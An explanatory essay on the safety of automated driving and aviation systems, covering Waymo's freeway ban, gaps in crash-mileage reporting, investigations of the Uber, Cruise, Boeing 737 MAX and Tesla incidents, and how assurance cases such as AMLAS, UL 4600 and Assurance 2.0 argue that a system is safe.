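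On 11 November, nearly a year after the service began, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, though Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in other states too.

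The first remedy dealt mainly with planned and announced closures, and the next failures involved cones on the road. The software released in June was supposed to handle cones, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. Construction zones vary enormously, so passing a set of known examples was evidently weak evidence that the software would handle new ones.

### Found in time, or tested on the public

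Waymo's defenders can point out that monitoring worked. The company found the first school-bus case itself, restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and says that the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A good software update also corrects thousands of cars, whereas fining a human driver for passing a school bus may correct only that driver. If Waymo had waited until its cars could handle every condition, people would have driven most of those 271 million miles instead, which the company estimates would have led to 841 more crashes with injuries.

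The opposite reading is that the failures were found by exposing schoolchildren, road workers and passengers to them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened its school-bus investigation after a media report, and an Austin school official counted violations that parents had good reason to fear. None of the conditions was unusual, and Kreitmann had named two of them before freeway service began. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, noted that the December recall had not fully solved the school-bus problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

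The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence than it seems. Eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in four such incidents would lead to a collision. Several of the incidents involved cars at the same closure, so the evidence may be even weaker.

It matters a lot whether the company could have avoided the condition while it worked on a fix. Waymo's good average on city streets is a strong argument for keeping its cars there, but it doesn't justify driving on freeways, where Waymo has published no comparable record and can suspend service without stopping the rest of its business. The same applies around schools. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so. With a narrower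 operational design domain, Waymo would have lost some rides at those times but kept most of the safety benefit.

For a fault that nobody had seen before, I would give the monitoring argument considerable weight.

It is much weaker once a fault returns after a repair, because the company then knows about the danger and knows that its tests missed it.

### Crashes without miles

Almost everything known about the safety of driverless cars in the United States concerns one company, Waymo. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Without mileage, crash counts are a poor measure of safety. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road, and its crash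 rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 possibly reportable crashes in the insurance institute's data, including those with a person supervising. If its cars had driven 2 million miles, that would be five crashes per million miles, worse than human drivers. If they had driven 10 million, it would be one per million, better than Waymo. Nobody outside the company can tell which mileage is closer to the truth.

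A count of zero injury crashes has the same problem. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until the following spring, when Understanding AI reviewed the reports. A fleet would need to drive about 2 million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate is lower than the human rate found by the insurance institute. Tesla also redacts most of the important details in its reports, so outsiders can't study what happened in its crashes.

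Because of these gaps, no one can rank the companies or check whether a new operator is getting safer as it grows. Nor can anyone tell whether Waymo's record reflects driverless technology in general or one unusually careful and well-funded company. Publication is voluntary, so a company with a poor record has little reason to reveal its mileage.

California publishes yearly mileage for companies with testing permits. The total was more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), but this covers only test driving in one state. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also want standard descriptions of damage and injuries, because reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

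Even those figures wouldn't show the kind of fault behind Waymo's recalls. To measure it, regulators would need to know how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, a flooded road or a closed lane, and how often they respond correctly. Operators could get much of this from their own recordings.

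## What accident investigations found

Investigators reconstruct a single accident from recordings and ask what would have prevented it. They do this to find out why a system failed, since crash rates measure only how often it fails. The causes can lie in the model, the requirements, the architecture (how the parts are connected and which can override which), human supervision or the organisation.

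### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car from a Volvo SUV, and a test operator sat at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph.

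| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
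| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore never detected that she was walking across the road, which her successive positions would have shown. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

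With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in the remaining 22 metres or so. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If an emergency required harder braking than that, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

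The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

Volvo's emergency braking might also have saved the woman, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no means of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test the same model of car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it.

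Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this on a closed course, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. But Uber had not designed its software to account for them. Its fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or up to 560,000 miles. Even with no serious failures, that distance would only support a claim that they occur less than once per 187,000 miles.

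The self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, but supervisors rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing them.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

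### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. In that time the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but drivers in California are supposed to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane.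 The robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not check for collisions between other road users.

The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and the Nissan's driver fled. She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it, about 0.8 seconds before the second impact. If the robotaxi had braked at that moment, it would have avoided her. But its software had stopped tracking her reliably, and it sent the braking command half a second later, when it detected something in the road. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel.

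The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone 100 feet if the software hadn't detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped it. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent attributed the second movement to three errors, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software didn't detect where the woman was, wrongly recorded that the side of the car had hit her, and had the wrong location for the car. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

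Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the problem was the kind of inadequate design that ISO 21448 covers. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a safe state. As Koopman argues, the recent history should have been enough to make the car wait for a remote assistant's permission. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

Those staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then met regulators. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise said it tried to send them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but connection problems meant they received only part of it. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement at a meeting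 the morning after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

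The company's failure to disclose that its car had dragged the woman contributed more than anything else to its downfall, but didn't cause her injuries. It mattered for safety because a regulator who doesn't know about the dragging can't judge whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved no machine learning. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 about 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after about six minutes, killing 157.

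The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. When a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS responded to the high reading as its specification required. It pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled the nose up again, and a few seconds later MCAS repeated the command. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

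Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. The NTSB reviewed that assumption in 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with those alarms as well, and their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

Boeing relied on the pilots to recover when the sensor gave a badly wrong reading. Suppose that happens once in 100,000 hours. To meet the usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the pilots would have to recover in roughly 9,999 of every 10,000 cases.

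MCAS also changed during development. The first version acted only when a second kind of sensor also detected a high g-force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the g-force condition no longer applied, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements staff about this extension.

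After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower the pilots.

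### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a person watches the road. Autopilot is an older, simpler system that also needs a person watching. NHTSA investigates both systems for defects that many cars share, so it publishes much less about each crash than the NTSB does.

One of these investigations concerns poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla added software to detect when conditions such as glare or airborne dust impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some,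 FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

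In March 2026, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA opening notice, 2026). It still had no published outcome in October, judging by the list of cases in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

Other investigations concern drivers who stop paying attention. In August 2021, NHTSA began examining 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles or driven into the scenes around them. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse, though the company disputed the agency's analysis. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks. By April 2024, NHTSA had found crashes involving updated cars and opened a review of whether the update was adequate. It opened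 another investigation in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

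Tesla monitors the driver mainly with a cabin camera, but according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore impair both the road-facing cameras and, if the driver puts on sunglasses, the cabin camera, which would be a common-cause failure of the car and its supervision.

Attentive supervision also gets harder as the automation improves. In its Uber report, the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Suppose a driver must intervene once every 100 miles to prevent a crash, and fails to do so 1% of the time. The car then crashes once every 10,000 miles. If engineers make these emergencies 100 times rarer, but the driver grows complacent and fails 20% of the time, the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. Crashes are then only five times rarer, despite the much larger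 drop in emergencies.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes more cases from redacted federal records. A crash that happened while a system was engaged wasn't necessarily caused by it, and the details that could settle the question are missing.

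### The causes side by side

| Cause | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco | Boeing 737 MAX | Tesla, poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or component | Kept changing its classification of the pedestrian | Lost track of the pedestrian and misjudged the impact | Angle sensor gave false readings; MCAS itself worked as specified | Missed or lost vehicles ahead in some crashes |
| Requirements | Did not cover people crossing away from crosswalks | Did not cover a person trapped under the car | Assumed that pilots would react quickly | Not public |
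| Architecture | Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Car could move again without human approval | One sensor, repeated commands | Cameras only |
| Human supervision | Operator watching a show | Remote staff connected too late | Pilots not told about MCAS | Drivers warned late or not at all |
| Organisation | No safety plan, little oversight of operators | Poor internal reporting and disclosure after the crash | Regulator misled about MCAS | Gaps in crash data |

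### Did process matter more than the model?

Many safety engineers would say that poor engineering process contributed to these accidents. Without any progress in AI, Uber could have kept a second operator or resolved the radar conflict before testing, as it did afterwards, and Boeing could have used both sensors. A careful hazard analysis might also have led Uber to plan for people crossing outside crosswalks and Cruise to plan for someone under the car.

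But better software would have prevented some of the harm. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the case. Still, one of their changes was to keep an object's history when its classification changed, which would clearly help. In San Francisco, software that kept track of the woman could have braked half a second earlier, and recognising her legs could have kept the car still.

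In Tempe, the woman would probably have lived if the software had predicted her path, if Volvo's braking had been on or if the operator had been watching the road. When removing any one of several causes would have prevented an accident, we can't learn from the accident alone which one mattered most. Courts sometimes have to divide responsibility anyway. A Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash, a figure that sets how much Tesla should pay but doesn't measure how much safer a better model would have made the car.

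The remedies differ in which other accidents they would prevent. Keeping an object's history helps when the software keeps changing its classification of the object. An attentive operator or an independent braking system can also help with errors nobody has thought of, which is a strong argument for backups. Cruise's car, like every other driverless car, had no driver to act as a backup, so its safety depended more on its software.

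Investigators also tend to find the kinds of causes they look for. Quinn Emanuel's task was to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and its report concentrates on management. Koopman points out that both commissioned reports left safety engineering practice out of their scope. The NTSB investigates to make recommendations, so it has good reason to look for causes that a company or regulator can correct. It counted Uber's patchy drug testing as a sign of a poor safety culture, even though it had ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash.

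Finding out whether a weak safety culture causes accidents requires comparing companies that had accidents with companies that didn't. Suppose 90% of developers that had a fatal crash had no safety plan beforehand. The lack of a plan would be an important warning sign if only 20% of other developers lacked one, but it wouldn't help predict crashes if 90% did. Accident reports provide only the figure for developers that crashed. It seems very plausible that Uber's lack of oversight made its operators less attentive, but we can't measure the effect from one crash.

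Accidents are a selected sample in another way, because they happen only when every safeguard has failed. Suppose operators prevent a crash in 99 of 100 emergencies. Investigators would see only the crashes, so every report would describe an operator who failed, and supervision would look useless. To learn how well supervision works, they would also need the company's records of the emergencies that ended safely.

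## Assurance cases: combining the evidence into one argument

A proof covers one property, an accident report explains one failure, and a road test covers only the conditions that occurred during it. An assurance case, or safety case, records the reasoning about whether such evidence together shows that a system is safe enough, so that other people can check it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition, in which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Railway and car makers already write these cases because the standards EN 50129 and ISO 26262 require them.

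### Claims, arguments and doubts

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the shuttle within nine metres". Evidence is a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims support a claim. A claim made without support is an assumption.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, build arguments from five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, making a vague term precise, calculating a value, and attaching evidence. Each step needs a side claim that explains why it is valid. For example, an engineer who splits "the shuttle is safe" into one claim for each hazard must also claim that the list of hazards is complete.

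A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. Suppose a log shows that a shuttle once took 12 metres to stop. That rebuts the claim about the brakes, because it is a reason to think the claim is false. If testers measured the braking distance only with an empty shuttle, that undercuts the claim instead, because the brakes may still be good enough but the tests don't show it.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to state both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that figure.

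### A small case for a daytime shuttle

Suppose a hospital wants to run three driverless shuttles on a fixed route through its grounds, only by day and at no more than 20 km/h. Each shuttle has a camera with a learned detector that finds people, and the shuttle brakes for them. A separate lidar guard brakes for anything within 10 metres. This distance is enough because a shuttle at top speed, with a 0.6-second delay and a deceleration of 3 m/s², stops in about 8.5 metres. Harder braking might throw standing passengers to the floor. Together the shuttles run for 10,000 hours a year.

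This case covers only the hazard that a shuttle keeps going towards a person in its path. A full case would cover every hazard, including that fall. The top claim here is that the hazard causes a collision less than once in a million hours, or once a century for the fleet, and that the shuttle doesn't make a collision worse by moving again.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By day, the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 people in the shuttle's path | Model | Statistics: no misses in 30,000 independent recorded encounters |
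| When the detector misses someone, the guard fails to prevent a collision less than once in 100 times | System | Controlled test: no collisions in 300 runs at a dummy with the detector disconnected |
| The guard's program orders braking whenever the lidar reports an object within 10 metres | System | Proof covering every possible lidar reading |
| The shuttles run the versions that the engineers tested | System | Process: release records and a software check at start-up |
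| Someone steps into a shuttle's path no more than once an hour | Surroundings | Data from use: 2,400 cases in 3,000 hours with an attendant on board |
| After any contact, the shuttle stays still until a person has checked around it | System | Accident investigation: a requirement added because of the Cruise crash, and a test of it |

The main step in the argument is a calculation:

1 per hour × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

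Confirming that rate by testing the whole shuttle would take three million hours without a collision, or 300 years for this fleet. The 30,000 recordings and 300 staged runs are feasible.

The claim about the guard is the weakest part of the argument. The testers disconnected the detector and drove at an upright dummy in ordinary daylight. In service, the guard matters only for people the detector has missed, and they may be difficult for the lidar to detect too. Someone who has fallen over looks unlike most training images and may also lie below the height at which the guard starts to count objects, since it has to ignore kerbs. If the guard fails for 20% of the people the detector misses, instead of 1%, the fleet will have a collision every five years.

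The testers can't repeat the runs with the kinds of people the detector missed, because it missed nobody in 30,000 encounters. They have to invent difficult cases, such as dummies that lie down, crouch or lean out from behind a bus shelter, and they may not think of the ones the detector would miss.

The claim about the detector also has a defeater. On a fixed route, the 30,000 encounters might involve the same few hundred employees walking to work, in which case they are little evidence of how well the detector recognizes a visitor in a wheelchair.

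### AMLAS and a published case

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Safety requirements: they turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness.
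3. Data: they specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. Learning: they train the model, test it internally and record why they chose it.
5. Verification: people sufficiently independent of the developers test it on data the developers haven't seen, or prove properties of it.
6. Deployment: engineers install it in the system, test the two together and plan for its errors.

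Each stage of AMLAS produces part of the argument. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are right, so the wider assurance case has to establish this. For the shuttle, AMLAS would mainly help support the claim about the detector.

The sixth stage requires engineers to show that the system tolerates the component's likely errors. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of frames. The car therefore uses the majority result from several frames, which helps only when the misses are scattered.

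Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. They limited its operational design domain to a country road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still needed 34 documents, data sets and other items.

In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 58 km/h when it hit them. Both runs passed because the test required only that SMIRK start braking, so a reader who saw just "25 out of 25 passed" might reasonably assume that nobody was hit.

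SMIRK also has a guard that rejects detections unlike the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for traffic cones. On the verification images, the guard cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also raised the share of images in which the system missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, but SMIRK still passed because the limit was 7%.

The detailed counts are less reassuring, because about 92% of the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker, and the training images contained no construction workers. Assuming he appeared at close range as often as the other two figures, a woman and a child, the system missed him in roughly 9% of those images. That is above the limit, but the average did not show it. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but they also published enough data for an outsider to find this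 defeater. Few companies publish that much.

### UL 4600, templates and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case that includes essentially everything relevant to the product's safety. Its long lists of topics, which extend to maintenance, the supply chain and disposal, remind engineers of things they might forget. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, the standard sets no pass mark and no benchmark for road tests. A company can therefore follow it and still choose too weak a target. In March 2023, seven months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, UL released a third edition that added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

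Bloomfield and colleagues wrote templates for the parts of an assurance case that autonomous systems make difficult: requirements, hazard analysis, a runtime guard, a learned sensor and later changes. The guard template has separate parts for checking the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour. Each template comes with a discussion and a list of likely defeaters, which make it more useful to someone who wants to challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues don't intend engineers simply to fill in the blanks.

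Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 has the strictest rules for reasoning. The smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. Engineers should accept a conclusion only if they can't conceive of new information that would change their minds. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they should search for defeaters systematically and record what they find. Before the case is complete, they must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

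Assurance 2.0 also asks engineers to consider whether a piece of evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the shuttle is safe. If a safe shuttle has a 99% chance of completing a trial week without an incident and a dangerous one has a 90% chance, a week without incidents raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to only 52%. If the trial were harder, so that a dangerous shuttle had only a 5% chance of passing and a safe one still had a 99% chance, a pass would raise it from 50% to 95%.

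Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what engineers measured from what they want to know. For example, engineers may have measured that a detector found everyone in 30,000 recordings, but they want to know whether it will find people on this route next year. Inferring one from the other requires an accepted theory, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI testing largely lacks such theories. I find this the most useful part of the method because it shows where a case assumes, without support, that test results will hold in service.

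These methods can be used together. The hospital's supplier could use AMLAS for the detector, the Adelard template for the guard and UL 4600 to check for omissions, then have other people search the whole case for defeaters.

### Keeping the case current

An assurance case can become wrong even if the shuttle doesn't change, for instance when the hospital opens a new entrance beside the route. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim no longer holds. Engineers can decide in advance what indicator level triggers a review and how to limit the service until the review is finished.

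| Claim | Indicator | Trigger | Limit in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses people | People the lidar registers near the shuttle but the detector doesn't | 10 in a month | 10 km/h, with an attendant |
| The guard catches what the detector misses | Weekly test with a dummy | One collision | No service |
| Few people step into the path | Braking for people ahead | More than one an hour over a month | No service on the busiest stretch |
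| The shuttle runs only by day | Light level | Too little light to finish the trip | Park at the next stop |

The first indicator counts everyone near the shuttle because people in its path are too rare to reveal a change in the miss rate quickly. If the fleet encounters one person in its path every hour and misses one in 10,000, it should miss about one a year, so a doubling of the miss rate could go unnoticed for years. But if 60 people pass the shuttles every hour and the same miss rate applies, the fleet should record about five misses a month.

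If misses are independent, a trigger of ten causes a false alarm about once every two and a half years. The trigger has a 93% chance of catching a tripling of the miss rate within a month, and a 54% chance of catching a doubling.

This indicator can't detect a problem with the weakest link. If the camera and the lidar both miss someone who has fallen, neither records the miss. The hospital would need another source of data, such as fixed cameras along the route or reports from staff.

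The limits also have to suit the system. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight. The car hands control back to a human driver when the light fades. The shuttle has no driver, so it needs a warning early enough to reach the next stop.

Engineers should also decide beforehand what evidence they would need to lift each limit. Otherwise they will decide under pressure from passenger complaints and financial losses. Waymo released an update for construction zones in June and then returned its cars to freeways, but by October they were entering closed lanes again.

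In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements so that the case stays up to date. Software could then flag a claim as soon as its evidence expired, though people would still have to decide whether new evidence was good enough.

### When someone else built the model

Suppose the supplier adds a general-purpose model that reads hand signals from people directing traffic. The model's developer knows nothing about the hospital, so the shuttle's builder still has to analyse the hazards and write and check the safety requirements.

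McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use a humanoid robot to show how much this work depends on the setting. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. Assessing a part for every possible use is difficult even without AI. The paper's example is an electric car motor that could drive one wheel or a whole axle, because analysing all the possible layouts is harder than analysing one actual car.

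A developer can still supply useful evidence. McDermid and colleagues suggest describing the general ways a model goes wrong, so that builders can work out what each would mean in their own systems. For instance, a developer might report that the model performs worse on images that differ from its training data. The builder of a car whose model was trained in France would then ask whether German road signs differ enough to cause a dangerous mistake.

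| What the model's developer can supply | What only the shuttle's builder can supply |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of error and what tends to cause them | The harm each error could do on this route |
| Test results, with the test conditions | Tests of the complete shuttle in its real surroundings |
| The sources of the training data and any earlier model it builds on | A check that the guard doesn't share the same weaknesses |
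| Notice of each update, and access to the old version | Evidence that the case still holds after the update |

The training sources matter because companies often adapt one general-purpose model for several jobs. If the supplier used two versions of the same model, one to read the hand signals and the other to check the answers, the two would be prone to common-cause failures. McDermid and colleagues warn of the same problem in arguments that use one AI as evidence that another is safe.

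They also observe that attempts to get around the safeguards of general-purpose models have succeeded in tens of percent of tests. A life-critical system might need to fail less than once in a million hours. But comparing these figures requires knowing what the model does in the system. If the hand-signal model can stop the shuttle but never start it, most of the model's mistakes will only cause delays.

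Updates are harder to deal with. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of a general-purpose model may change it and the application builder can't prevent this, so the builder can't freeze the version that the case describes. The shuttle's supplier could insist on a fixed version in its contract with the owner. If the owner refuses, the supplier shouldn't let any important claim depend on the model.

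### Nimrod and the paper exercise

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). He called it essentially a paperwork exercise. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Arguing that a system is safe can leave people little time to make it safe.

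Defenders of safety cases reply that this was a bad one. Haddon-Cave himself wanted them to manage risk instead of assuming safety, so he was asking for better ones. This defence is fair, but anyone could make it after any failure. Their usefulness depends on whether ordinary companies, with deadlines and a product to sell, will usually write good safety cases.

Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of assurance cases, doubts them because of confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Andrew Rae reported that Leveson was also concerned that regulators who read the argument start to think the same way. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes research suggesting that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even impossible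 to produce.

Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same discussion, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. These replies suggest that safety cases aren't uniquely prone to bias, but they don't show that the bias is small.

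Searching for defeaters should help if the right people do it. A team that overlooked the construction worker the first time may well overlook him again. McDermid and colleagues favour having a separate team write a "risk case" opposing the assurance case, and giving both to the regulator. I think this is the best remedy, provided someone other than the developer chooses and pays the second team.

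Another objection is that confidence in a whole case can't be calculated from confidence in its parts alone, because it also depends on how the doubts are related. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the shuttle's six claims. If all the doubts had one cause, the assessor could be 95% sure that all six are true. If the doubts were independent, the figure would be 74%. In the worst case, where no two claims could be false together, it would be 70%. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate a single figure for the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA study, reports little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer only an example with a plausible answer.

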